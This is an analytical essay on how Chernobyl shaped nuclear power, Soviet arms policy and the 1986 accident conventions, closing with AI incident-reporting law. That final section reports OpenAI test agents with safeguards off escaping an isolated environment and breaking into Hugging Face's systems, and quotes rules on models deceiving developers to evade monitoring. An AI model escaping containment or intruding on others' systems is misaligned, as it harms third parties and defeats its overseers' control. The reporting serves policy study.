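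Demand also helps explain which countries kept building reactors. The IIIEE, an environmental institute at Lund University in Sweden, describes research showing that rich or large countries adopted nuclear power between the 1960s and 1980s if their electricity use was growing fast and they lacked very large fossil fuel reserves. Japan and South Korea, which had to import most of their energy, kept building after Chernobyl.

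The accident's effect is harder to separate from that of rising costs. Csereklyei found no significant effect from interest rates or inflation, but had incomplete data on both and no measure of construction costs. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* attributes high costs partly to stricter safety standards and partly to a shortage of experienced builders once fewer plants were under construction. Chernobyl may have contributed to both, so rising costs could partly be an indirect effect of the accident. Overall, the evidence suggests that Chernobyl deepened and prolonged an existing slump, particularly in Europe, but by much less than 90 percent.

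Makarin and colleagues offer a political explanation for why the slump lasted. They find that growth in the number of plants fell immediately and permanently after Chernobyl, mainly in democracies. In the United States, fossil fuel companies gave more to politicians after the accident, and those who received the money became more likely to vote against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions spoke against nuclear power more often. This is good evidence that rival industries exploited the accident, but weaker evidence that they caused the slump, since American companies had stopped building new reactors years earlier.

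The same study suggests that building fewer reactors did not necessarily make nuclear power safer. Democracies kept old plants running past their planned retirement dates to meet demand, and such plants reported more incidents.

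## Did Chernobyl slow the nuclear arms race?

Gorbachev was already trying to end the nuclear arms race when the Chernobyl reactor exploded, and the accident seems to have strengthened his resolve. It probably also helped revive a Soviet pause in nuclear testing that had lapsed two weeks before. But the known records do not show that the accident changed the Soviet terms for cutting missiles or admitting inspectors, and it had little visible effect on American policy. Even so, of all the responses to Chernobyl, this one comes closest to a revaluation, in which a government changes its aims as well as its methods.

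### What Soviet leaders said about nuclear war

In his television address of 14 May 1986, Gorbachev said the country had "confronted in reality the sinister power of uncontrolled nuclear energy", as Time reported. He said the accident "showed again what an abyss will open if nuclear war befalls mankind", according to the Los Angeles Times. He extended the Soviet pause in nuclear tests until 6 August, the anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing. He also offered to meet President Reagan in Hiroshima, or in any European capital willing to host them, to agree on a complete test ban (The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet extends test ban. Cites Chernobyl as ominous warning*).

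Gorbachev also compared the accident to nuclear war in private. In Politburo notes published by the National Security Archive, he told colleagues that after "one or two accidents like this" the country would have it "worse than from a total nuclear war". This remark is better evidence of his views than a televised speech, because he had no foreign audience to impress. But he was pressing ministries to take responsibility for the clean-up at the time, so he may have been thinking more about reactors than weapons.

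According to the historian Zubok's *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, Gorbachev tried a new argument that summer on the former American president Richard Nixon, who was visiting Moscow. He said that a country that fell behind in the arms race could explode all its weapons on its own soil, killing itself but also slowly killing its rival. On this reasoning, military superiority is worthless because fallout crosses borders, as Chernobyl had just shown.

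Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later said the accident "tore the blindfold from our eyes" and convinced the leadership that politics could not be separated from morality. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, wrote in his memoirs that after the accident, nuclear danger was no longer abstract to Soviet people. In a twentieth-anniversary article on the Gorbachev Foundation's website, Gorbachev cited an expert estimate that a single SS-18, the heaviest Soviet missile, could contain a hundred Chernobyls.

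Akhromeyev had directed the army's part in the clean-up, which involved 22,500 servicemen and more than 18,000 flights, according to his report in the National Security Archive collection. Zubok writes that the mobilisation reminded senior officials of the Second World War. For decades Soviet leaders had drawn from that war the lesson that their forces must never again be weaker than an enemy's. Zubok, following the political scientist Robert English, argues that they drew the opposite lesson from Chernobyl, that they should give up secrecy and rethink what security meant.

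In late May, Gorbachev told senior diplomats in a closed speech that a world war would be an "absolute evil" and that nobody could win such a war or the arms race. Zubok traces the main idea to Gorbachev's address to the party congress in February, before the accident, although the timing of the May speech suggests a link with Chernobyl.

### A policy already under way

On 15 January 1986, more than three months before the accident, Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. In the first stage, the United States and the Soviet Union would halve their long-range arsenals and remove their medium-range missiles from Europe. Britain, France and China would join in the second stage.

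Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* traces the plan to the spring of 1985, when Akhromeyev and a few General Staff officers began drafting it in secret. They had it more or less ready by that summer, but held it back until Gorbachev had met Reagan in Geneva in November and learned that Reagan also wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Anatoly Chernyaev, who soon became Gorbachev's foreign policy aide, wrote in his diary on 18 January 1986 that Gorbachev seemed to have "decided to end the arms race at all costs".

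Some of the drafters expected Washington to refuse the proposal and wanted it for propaganda. If Washington accepted, the Soviet Union would still have the larger conventional forces in Europe. Gorbachev took abolition more seriously than the drafters did, and he could hold his generals to a proposal they had written themselves.

Soviet planners had understood the effects of fallout for years before Chernobyl. Official doctrine called for Warsaw Pact armies to advance 150 kilometres a day across Europe. General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 found that on a nuclear battlefield the armies would advance less than 50 kilometres a day, and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation poisoning. The planners kept these findings to themselves because party doctrine required plans that ended in victory. Gorbachev said in 1994 that he had known about the research on nuclear winter when he took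 charge of the arsenal in March 1985. Chernobyl may have made dangers he already knew about more vivid to him.

Gorbachev also had economic reasons to disarm. Zubok explains that reformers blamed the pursuit of military equality with the United States for low living standards and neglected civilian industry. The accident made this problem worse and, Zubok writes in *Gorbachev and the Chernobyl Disaster*, wrecked the leadership's long-term economic calculations. Chernobyl could therefore have pushed Gorbachev towards disarmament by leaving him with less money, even if it had not changed his view of nuclear war.

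### The pause in testing

The Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, almost nine months before the accident, and invited the United States to do the same. Gorbachev extended the pause by three months at the start of 1986 and was pressing Washington to join it that February (Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986)). The United States kept testing, and after a test on 10 April, the Soviet government announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the pause.

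The Soviet Union had not resumed nuclear testing when Chernobyl exploded, and on 14 May Gorbachev renewed the pause. This is the 1986 Soviet decision on nuclear arms that the accident most plausibly changed. A nuclear test in May, while much of Europe was throwing away milk and vegetables, would have been a political disaster for Moscow. But the government might have held back even without the accident, to protect its propaganda campaign.

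The pause delayed Soviet weapons development. Holloway's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik* includes four Soviet policy papers from the autumn of 1986. According to the longest, the Soviet Union had postponed three tests for a laser powered by a nuclear explosion, while the Americans had continued theirs and moved ahead. It recommended that, if the United States still refused to join the pause, the Soviet Union should propose a test ban starting one or two years later and use the interval to catch up "on a speeded-up schedule". The pause was real restraint in the sense that the armed forces put off tests they wanted.

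A lasting test ban would also have served Soviet interests. Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a research programme for a partly space-based missile shield, and some of the weapons under study needed nuclear tests. Chernyaev advised Gorbachev that "if there are no tests, there will be no SDI."

In August Gorbachev extended the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests again, to 1 January 1987. The State Department replied that a moratorium was not in the security interests of the United States or its allies (the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986)). An American analysis in the Reagan Library suggested that the extension was controversial in Moscow. Gorbachev had twice gone on television to answer letters from citizens who feared that a unilateral halt would endanger the country. The day after the second broadcast, the Central Committee summoned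 senior media and propaganda officials. Within a week the Kremlin was sponsoring peace rallies, and *Pravda* printed an open letter from Soviet war veterans to American ones (The Press' *Kremlin sponsors peace rallies* (1986)). Because Gorbachev had to sell an unpopular policy, he had good reason to mention Chernobyl whether or not it had changed his own mind.

The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the Soviet pause, including one in early February 1987. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February. Underground tests release little radiation if nothing goes wrong, so Gorbachev could have feared nuclear war as much as he said and still ordered them. But his fear was not enough to keep the Soviet Union from testing while the United States continued.

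Chernobyl may also have had a slower effect on nuclear testing, through public opinion. In February 1989 an underground test at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan leaked radioactive gas, and the poet Olzhas Suleimenov founded a movement to close the site. Its protests forced the government to cancel tests, and the Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990. By then people knew far more about Chernobyl and could protest openly, so the accident's influence is hard to separate from that of the leak and glasnost.

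### What the Reykjavik records contain

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. Gorbachev offered to halve long-range weapons, including the heavy missiles that most worried US officials, and to remove all Soviet and American medium-range missiles from Europe. He also dropped his demand for limits on British and French weapons. The two leaders came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons. The talks collapsed because Gorbachev wanted to confine work on SDI to the laboratory for ten years and Reagan refused.

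Some of these terms went further than the January plan, and the recorded reasons for the change are economic and tactical. Chernyaev disliked the first draft of the Soviet position, which Akhromeyev had helped to write, because he wanted proposals bold enough to stun Reagan. Gorbachev largely took his advice. The Arms Control Association's *Reykjavik* quotes Gorbachev warning colleagues that without compromises "we will be pulled into an arms race beyond our power".

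None of the four papers in Holloway's collection mentions Chernobyl, and neither does the National Security Archive's record of the Politburo's discussion after the summit, *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986). Gorbachev told the meeting that an agreement would have made it easier to speed up the country's development, "and this is the main thing". He also wanted to keep pacifism out of the armed forces and leave military spending alone. His colleagues mostly congratulated him and discussed how to turn the summit's failure into good publicity.

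The nuclear accident that the Politburo discussed just before Reykjavik was the loss of a submarine, not Chernobyl. The Soviet submarine, which carried nuclear missiles, had caught fire and sunk in the Atlantic a few days earlier. Gorbachev reminded his colleagues that "everybody saw what shape we are in". He took the sinking as a sign of Soviet weakness, which was another reason to avoid an expensive arms race.

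These omissions are only weak evidence against Chernobyl's influence. Officials who prepare negotiating positions write about warheads and ranges, and rarely explain why their leader cares about the subject. According to Zubok, Gorbachev later described the summit's psychological effect on him as "comparable to Chernobyl", so he clearly remembered the accident as a great shock. But *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) reports that he repeatedly told the officials preparing for the summit that his goal was still the complete elimination of nuclear weapons under the January programme, which he had announced before the accident.

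### Inspections

For most of the Cold War, Soviet governments treated inspectors as spies. This changed quickly in 1986 and 1987. Gorbachev had already accepted on-site inspection in principle in January 1986, three months before Chernobyl. The accident discredited secrecy, and if that contributed to the change, it did so by helping to turn his general promise into specific commitments.

The first commitment came in Stockholm in September 1986, when 35 states agreed on measures to reduce the risk of a surprise attack in Europe. Each had to announce large military exercises in advance and accept up to three inspections a year on its territory, with no right of refusal. Zubok attributes the Soviet concession to Gorbachev's decision, immediately after Chernobyl, to seek a breakthrough in arms control. The order of events fits, but Zubok cites no document in which anyone gives the accident as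 the reason.

Chernobyl does not seem to have changed Soviet commanders' minds about secrecy. Akhromeyev had seen more of the accident than almost any other senior officer, yet he and his colleagues resisted on-site inspections and gave in only under pressure from the political leadership under Gorbachev.

A second opening came from scientists. In late May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up earthquake-measuring instruments near both countries' nuclear test sites, to show that a test ban could be checked. An American team was working near Semipalatinsk by July. The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, who arranged the project on the Soviet side, was also one of Gorbachev's advisers on Chernobyl, but he had been discussing the idea with American scientists since 1985. The project had some influence on official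 policy, because one of Holloway's papers suggests drawing on the Americans' experience in negotiations about test limits. But when the Soviet Union resumed testing, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during its tests.

The strictest inspections came with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. Inspectors visited missile bases, and each side stationed a permanent team outside one of the other's missile factories. In March 1987 the Soviet government had proposed inspections at any time and place, which was more than the Americans would accept.

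Savranskaya and Blanton explain the Soviet path to the treaty in detail without mentioning Chernobyl. At Reykjavik Gorbachev had refused to settle medium-range missiles separately from SDI. He dropped that condition in February 1987, after his adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued that a quick, separate treaty was the best way to get a larger one before Reagan left office. Soviet scientists had also persuaded him that SDI was less threatening than he had feared. In April he agreed to include a new missile, the Oka, over the military's objections. When a West German amateur pilot landed a small plane beside Red Square in May, Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace the defence minister. Such dismissals explain the generals' compliance better than a change of heart after Chernobyl does.

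### Cause or useful argument?

Scholars disagree about how much the accident mattered. Zubok gives it the most weight, writing that Gorbachev was still torn between abolishing nuclear weapons and answering SDI when Chernobyl "forced his hand." In Zubok's account, disarmament began as a way out of a diplomatic deadlock, and after the accident it became part of a plan to remake world politics. But Zubok still concludes that Gorbachev's main reasons for disarming were his reform agenda and the ideology behind it.

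Others give the accident a smaller role. The political scientist Janice Gross Stein, whom Savranskaya and Blanton quote, thinks Gorbachev learned mainly from Soviet specialists, from foreign leaders and by trial and error. Matthew Evangelista credits an international movement of scientists and activists with the idea of the test moratorium, and especially with its survival after the United States refused to join. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that economic decline left the Soviet Union little choice but to retreat. Zubok accepts that budget pressures were serious by the end of 1988, but considers them much less decisive than the reform agenda.

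There is little evidence that Chernobyl caused Soviet leaders to change their positions on nuclear weapons. If the accident had been only a useful argument, Gorbachev would have raised it mostly with people he wanted to persuade, in support of policies he already had. If it was a cause, the records should show someone changing position soon afterwards and giving the accident as the reason to colleagues they did not need to persuade. Gorbachev's remark to the Politburo was private, but he did not connect it with any decision about weapons. The memoirs describe a change of mind, but they date from years later, when Chernobyl had become the accepted symbol of Soviet failure. Akhromeyev's conduct in 1986 does not match the change of mind that his memoirs might suggest.

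The most useful evidence would be a record of what the leadership intended to do about testing between 11 April and 14 May. If the Politburo had approved a test date and cancelled it after the accident, that would be strong evidence that Chernobyl was a cause. If it had already decided to wait, Gorbachev only gave a new reason for an existing policy in his address. General Staff papers might also show whether officers revised their view of nuclear war that summer, but those archives remain closed.

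On present evidence, the accident probably reinforced Gorbachev's beliefs and made it harder for others in Moscow to argue against them. It is much less likely to have created them.

### Did the rivalry change?

For the arms race to slow, the United States also had to change course or come to trust the Soviet Union. American officials did not see Chernobyl as a warning about their own weapons. Soon after the accident, Jack Matlock, a Soviet specialist on Reagan's staff, wrote a memo calling it a "PR fiasco" for Moscow. He advised the White House not to exploit it too openly, because that might offend Europeans or corner Gorbachev. In the memo, which is in the National Security Archive collection, he also predicted that antinuclear feeling would surge unless Washington moved quickly to lead public opinion. That summer in Vienna, American negotiators were still resisting any mention of nuclear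 weapons in the treaty on accident warnings.

Reagan already disliked nuclear weapons before Chernobyl. When the abolition proposal arrived in January, he wrote in his diary that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down". Most of his officials and allies opposed it, and Chernobyl doesn't seem to have changed their minds. At the end of May, Gorbachev (1986) wrote to Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, that the lessons of the accident should serve all mankind, but she went on defending nuclear deterrence in their meetings.

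The two leaders at Reykjavik shared a goal but could not agree. In the overnight talks between officials, the Soviet adviser Georgy Arbatov told the Americans that their plan to keep developing missile defences while both sides disarmed would require "an exceptional level of trust". The Chernobyl accident had done nothing to create that trust. Each side might sincerely fear nuclear war, but neither could be sure what the other would do once it had given up its own weapons. Savranskaya and Blanton find that trust grew through the summits, and Matlock later pointed to the Soviet offers on inspection as the clearest sign of it.

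According to estimates by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, who track nuclear stockpiles, the Soviet arsenal peaked at about 40,000 weapons in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl accident, and then began to shrink. The timing is weak evidence that Chernobyl led to the decline, because the first cuts required by the INF Treaty did not begin until 1988, and Gorbachev did not announce a cut in military spending until January 1989.

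## Why did states agree so quickly on so little?

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the conventions on accident warnings and assistance about two weeks before the Reykjavik summit broke down. Governments moved fast because drafts already existed, the fallout had reached many countries, and leaders wanted to show that nuclear power was under control. They agreed on little mainly because several governments with large nuclear industries would not give outsiders authority over their reactors, and nuclear-armed states would not accept a duty to report accidents with weapons. Cold War distrust explains less than one might expect, since many of the recorded objections to stronger terms came from the West.

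### Ready drafts and willing leaders

The accident conventions were drafted in four weeks, and each needed the consent of only three states to take effect. The 1980 convention on protecting nuclear material from theft needed 21 ratifications and had still not taken effect in September 1986. In the IAEA's *Record of the Second Plenary Meeting* (1987), the Chinese delegate praises the speed of the drafting as unprecedented. In the IAEA's *Record of the Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1987), the Philippine delegate also calls it unprecedented, but complains that governments had not had time to study the texts carefully.

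*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, offers a useful model of such moments, based on interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. Kingdon argued that three things usually develop separately. Officials come to see a condition as a problem. Specialists work out solutions, often years before anyone wants them. Politics changes, for instance when public opinion shifts or new leaders take office. Policy is most likely to change when all three come together, and the opportunity rarely lasts long.

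The IAEA's guidelines offered a solution in 1985, but few governments saw an urgent problem until Chernobyl. Political support followed within four weeks. In early May, G7 leaders meeting in Tokyo called for one agreement on reporting accidents and another on mutual help. Gorbachev proposed an early warning system on 14 May, the Austrian chancellor proposed both conventions the next day, and the IAEA's board commissioned them on 21 May. By the time the experts met in July, leaders on both sides of the Cold War had publicly backed the idea.

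The existing drafts explain how quickly states agreed much better than they explain what states agreed to. The IAEA also had a large set of reactor safety standards ready, which West Germany and Austria wanted to make mandatory, but governments left them as advice. Governments also removed some of the stronger provisions from the drafts they did use, including the one on making best efforts to help. Kingdon's model has a separate weakness, because you can find a problem, a solution and some favourable politics after almost any agreement. The model is more informative when one of the three is missing, as favourable politics was after Three Mile Island.

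### Restoring confidence in nuclear power

Delegates to the special session in September spoke openly about wanting to regain the public's trust. According to the IAEA's record of the opening meeting, Blix told them that hostility to nuclear power had grown in many countries and that some parties were promising to dismantle it. Nuclear plants supplied 15 percent of the world's electricity, and Blix argued that they could supply more only if people trusted them again. No government could restore that trust alone, because an accident in one country might change attitudes in all the others. Walter Wallmann, the West German environment minister, said people were asking whether nuclear power was still morally justified. The Indonesian delegate worried that developing countries might lose access to a cheap source of energy.

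These were public speeches at an agency whose job included promoting nuclear power, so they are better evidence of what governments wanted people to hear than of their full motives. Still, the motive is plausible and fits the speed of the agreement, since governments facing frightened voters needed something to announce that year.

Austria doesn't fit this account. Its voters had rejected nuclear power in a 1978 referendum, and its foreign minister, Peter Jankowitsch, told the session that the world should abandon the technology. Yet Austria was among the first to call for the conventions and wanted them to be stricter. It had received the fallout without benefiting from the reactors, which was reason enough to want a treaty.

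The wish to reassure people could also have produced a stronger treaty. According to the IAEA, Italy's expert had argued in August that the duty to warn had to be broad because his government would find it hard to keep developing nuclear power without public support. Wallmann wanted every state to accept regular visits by the IAEA's safety teams for much the same reason. If the aim was to reassure the public, most governments must have hoped that a modest agreement would be enough.

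### Who controls a country's reactors?

Alain Madelin, the French industry minister, gave the clearest defence of national control, saying that each country had to bear full responsibility for the safety of its plants and that making this responsibility international would weaken it. Peter Walker, the British energy secretary, ruled out an international inspectorate, even a European one. He cited the variety of reactors, language differences, and the need for inspectors to be permanently near the plants. His Canadian counterpart, Marcel Masse, called the situation a paradox, because the wind crossed borders but only the state that owned a reactor could make it safe.

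*Nuclear Safety After Chernobyl* (Cameron, 1988), an early legal analysis, similarly finds that governments saw a common interest in organising safety internationally but were determined to keep national control.

Some of their reasons were sound. A regulator that knows a plant well will usually spot problems sooner than a visiting team, and Blix accepted that differences between reactors made common rules difficult. But many states had already given up some sovereignty under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, by accepting compulsory IAEA inspections to check that they were not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Jankowitsch wanted to extend this system to reactor safety. Governments had accepted the inspections when enough powerful states feared the spread of the bomb, but in 1986 too few of those states felt as strongly about unsafe power stations. Cost may have mattered as well,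 since a binding standard could have forced governments to rebuild or close old plants.

Military secrecy explains why the conventions left out weapons accidents. The Indian delegate said they were left out because the defence services in certain countries objected, and the American expert's account of his instructions supports this. But secrecy cannot explain why the duty to warn is so vague for civilian power stations, which had few military secrets to protect.

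### Did the Cold War limit the agreement?

The two blocs distrusted each other. John Herrington, the American energy secretary, said the session would have been unnecessary if "one country" had met its international responsibilities. Shcherbina, who led the Soviet delegation, used much of his speech to argue that real nuclear safety required an end to weapons tests. Neither superpower would let an international court settle disputes about the conventions.

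But the disagreements over safety did not follow Cold War lines. West Germany wanted mandatory standards, while its allies Britain and France defended national control. The Soviet Union proposed that countries building or operating nuclear plants agree to follow the IAEA's technical recommendations. Iran suggested that the article on agreements between neighbours mention advance emergency planning. Iran's expert reported that some experts disliked the word "emergency", and that only the American expert still objected after Iran offered to drop the word. In August 1986 a joint American-Soviet committee on peaceful nuclear energy met for the first time in eight years.

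The Soviet proposal deserves some scepticism. Moscow risked little by making it as long as other governments were unlikely to accept, and Shcherbina's own experts had warned that the RBMK would fare badly in an international inspection. Western governments did not take up the offer, so they did not find out how far it went. Distrust may also have kept governments from proposing some ideas, which the records would not show, but on the existing evidence it is the weakest of the explanations.

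### Safety as a common interest

The two superpowers could cooperate on reactor safety partly because they were not competing over it. Safer Soviet power stations did not put the United States at a disadvantage, and an accident at a Soviet plant could damage the American nuclear industry. With missile cuts, each side had to worry about the military balance.

Governments were most willing to share information that gave their rivals no advantage. In four weeks of negotiations, the experts agreed to cover accidents at military reactors but not those involving nuclear weapons. A rival might learn little from a report of a military reactor accident, but a report of a weapons accident could reveal where the weapon was.

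Even so, civilian reactor safety involved some commercial rivalry. Madelin insisted that the accident had resulted from a particular technology and should not cast doubt on other designs. Masse told delegates that five of the world's 15 best-performing reactors in 1985 were CANDUs, which Canada exported. Manufacturers and their governments had reason to stress how different their reactors were, and common rules would have made this harder.

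The lack of a serious contest made agreement easier, but it gave governments no reason to accept expensive duties, and in 1986 they did not adopt strict safety standards for civilian plants.

### Three accidents compared

Two other accidents help to sort out these explanations.

| | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Fukushima, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to other countries | None of note | Contaminated food across much of Europe | Very low doses, some contamination of the Pacific |
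| Warning to other countries | Not a major grievance | None for nearly three days | Within hours, with gaps |
| What already existed | A failed draft from the 1960s | Guidelines and an experienced agency | The 1986 conventions and the 1994 safety convention |
| First international response | Guidelines, expert visits and a system for sharing reports of incidents | Two treaties in five months | An action plan in six months |

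After Fukushima, governments endorsed the IAEA's Action Plan on Nuclear Safety in September 2011, acting about as quickly as they had in 1986 but without writing a new treaty. The plan covered 12 areas, including plant assessments and emergency planning, as Liberatore describes, but it was voluntary.

States wanted to restore confidence after all three accidents, so that desire cannot explain why only Chernobyl led quickly to treaties. The result could also be weak without the Cold War. After Fukushima, the United States and Russia were both among the opponents of Switzerland's attempt to tighten the safety convention. Concern about national control is consistent with all three cases, since none produced binding technical standards for reactors worldwide.

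Unlike Three Mile Island and Fukushima, Chernobyl did serious damage abroad, and the Soviet government gave no warning. This angered neighbouring states and exposed an obvious gap in the law. There was a similar gap after Three Mile Island, but no neighbouring state had been harmed, and governments expected a treaty to take too long. By the time of Fukushima in 2011, governments had already filled the most obvious gaps, so it was easier to argue for using the existing treaties better than for writing another.

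Three cases are too few to separate the effect of the fallout from the effect of the Soviet silence. The cases are also connected, because the response to Three Mile Island supplied the drafts for the 1986 conventions, and the response to Chernobyl reduced the need for a new treaty after Fukushima in 2011.

### Was the result really so narrow?

Judging the conventions only by their wording may be too harsh. Before 1986, governments treated the safety of a power station as its owner's business. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and the International Atomic Energy Agency conclude that governments stopped regarding it as a strictly national matter after the accident. Even Madelin and Masse, who defended national control, accepted that other countries had a right to information and a legitimate interest in safety.

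States also did more than the texts required, most clearly when Japan sent hundreds of messages about Fukushima under the voluntary clause. Argentina and Brazil, long-time nuclear rivals, signed a protocol on prompt information and mutual help on 29 July 1986, while experts were still negotiating the conventions in Vienna. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1987), they gave themselves six months to work out the procedures.

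Several delegates described the conventions as a beginning. Sweden's expert called them a foundation for further cooperation, and Masse called them framework agreements that needed refining. The Polish delegate suggested at the close that governments had taken the first and perhaps hardest step.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which followed eight years later, seems to support them. Blix had suggested its central idea in his opening speech in 1986: governments might present their safety programmes to one another for peer review, much as OECD countries did with their economic policies. His speech shows that the idea was around at the time, but not that the two accident conventions led to the later one. The collapse of the Soviet Union made the idea more urgent, because it left several newly independent or democratic states in charge of Soviet-designed reactors that worried their neighbours.

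### Did agreement use up the pressure for more?

Critics could argue that the quick treaties demanded too little of governments. By October 1986 they could tell voters that they had acted, even though most of the harder proposals had gone back to the IAEA's board. The IAEA's *Record of the Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1987), which covers the closing session, shows that Austria joined the consensus because the board would consider its draft resolution later. At the same session, the Mexican delegate, speaking for the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, said it was "by no means easy" to wait longer for what one considered one's due.

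Later events give this argument some support. An international conference did not call for a safety treaty until 1991. Blix had told reporters that the texts were the "common denominator that was achievable today", according to the Los Angeles Times. His remark implied that more might be achievable later, but governments have never adopted the broader duty to warn that Italy wanted.

It is hard to show that a longer negotiation would have produced more. France and Britain showed no sign of conceding on national control, and public anger might have faded as the talks continued. Seven years had passed since Three Mile Island without a treaty, so holding out for more in 1986 could have left governments with only the guidelines.

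The record of other treaties is mixed on whether weak agreements become stronger. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required little more than research and cooperation, but governments added binding limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later and then tightened them. New evidence, including the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, helped them do this. The later work by Downs and others that Handl cited suggests that such strengthening is not typical.

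Each modest nuclear safety agreement left texts, officials and habits that governments could use later, but it did little to create pressure for a stronger one. The guidelines became treaties only after Chernobyl, and the peer review that Blix suggested became a legal duty only after the Soviet collapse made Western governments worry about the region's reactors. After the further shock of Fukushima, Switzerland proposed an amendment, but the opponents of binding rules still prevailed.

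## What rules would apply to an AI accident today?

No treaty obliges a government to warn other countries of an AI accident. The duties in force in December 2026 fall on companies, which must report some incidents to officials in the European Union, California and China. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. California officials concluded that their law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

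### What companies must report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The deadlines run from when a company learns that its model was involved.

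California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database of AI laws. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and death or injury results.
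- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, such as a cyberattack by a model without human supervision.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

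The theft of a model counts in California only if someone is hurt, but under the European code it can count as a serious cybersecurity breach.

China has rules on generative AI services and on labelling AI-generated content, but its shortest reporting deadline comes from general rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025. Whoever runs the affected network must report the incident, so if one company's AI broke into another's systems, the victim would have to report it first.

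| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights. The code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for most other harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
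| California, SB 53 | The four kinds of incident above | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the urgent case, any suitable authority | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Much as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
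| China, cybersecurity incident rules | Serious harm to a network, its data or its services, whatever the cause | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | Regulators and police, or the provincial internet authority | Fines under existing law, heavier if a late or false report leads to serious harm |

California's maximum penalty is small for companies of this size. Lawmakers cut it from $10 million before the bill passed, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

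### Must one government warn another?

The nearest thing to such a duty is in EU cybersecurity law. Under a 2022 directive, NIS2, a national authority that learns of a significant incident affecting several member states must, where appropriate, inform the other affected states. The directive covers computer break-ins generally, so it would cover one by AI agents. Like the European alert system for radiation, it applies among governments that already share a court.

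Elsewhere, governments have created forums to discuss AI. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) lists United Nations resolutions on AI, an independent scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. None of these is a system for warning other countries of an accident. The United Nations also keeps a directory of official contacts for cyber incidents, but governments join it voluntarily and do not have to use it.

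A government could still appeal to the principle of good neighbourliness, but that principle is as vague about AI accidents as it was about reactor accidents in April 1986.

### Who knew about the July break-in, and when?

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models were running as agents, meaning they could use software tools and work for long periods without human direction. They were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they got into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data.

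OpenAI later published a technical report with a detailed chronology. Its staff had received alerts about the agents' activity on 27 June and 5 July. They let the test continue after the first alert, then took the affected system offline and added restrictions after the second, but tests resumed on 7 July. The company acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not grasp the significance of the agents' actions.

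Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI began investigating after a new alert on 19 July. On 20 July it linked the attack to its own agents and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told the public. According to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), which cites Reuters, the FBI knew about the attack well before OpenAI noticed it.

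OpenAI took about nine days from the start of the intrusion to discover its own part in it, then disclosed it about a day later. In Moscow, by contrast, the leadership soon knew the truth about Chernobyl but withheld it. OpenAI had good reason to be quick, because Hugging Face's investigators had already found traces of its systems, much as Swedish monitoring stations had detected fallout from Chernobyl in 1986. A legal deadline would have made little difference, since it starts only when the developer discovers the incident.

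### Did OpenAI have to report it?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far less than $1 billion.

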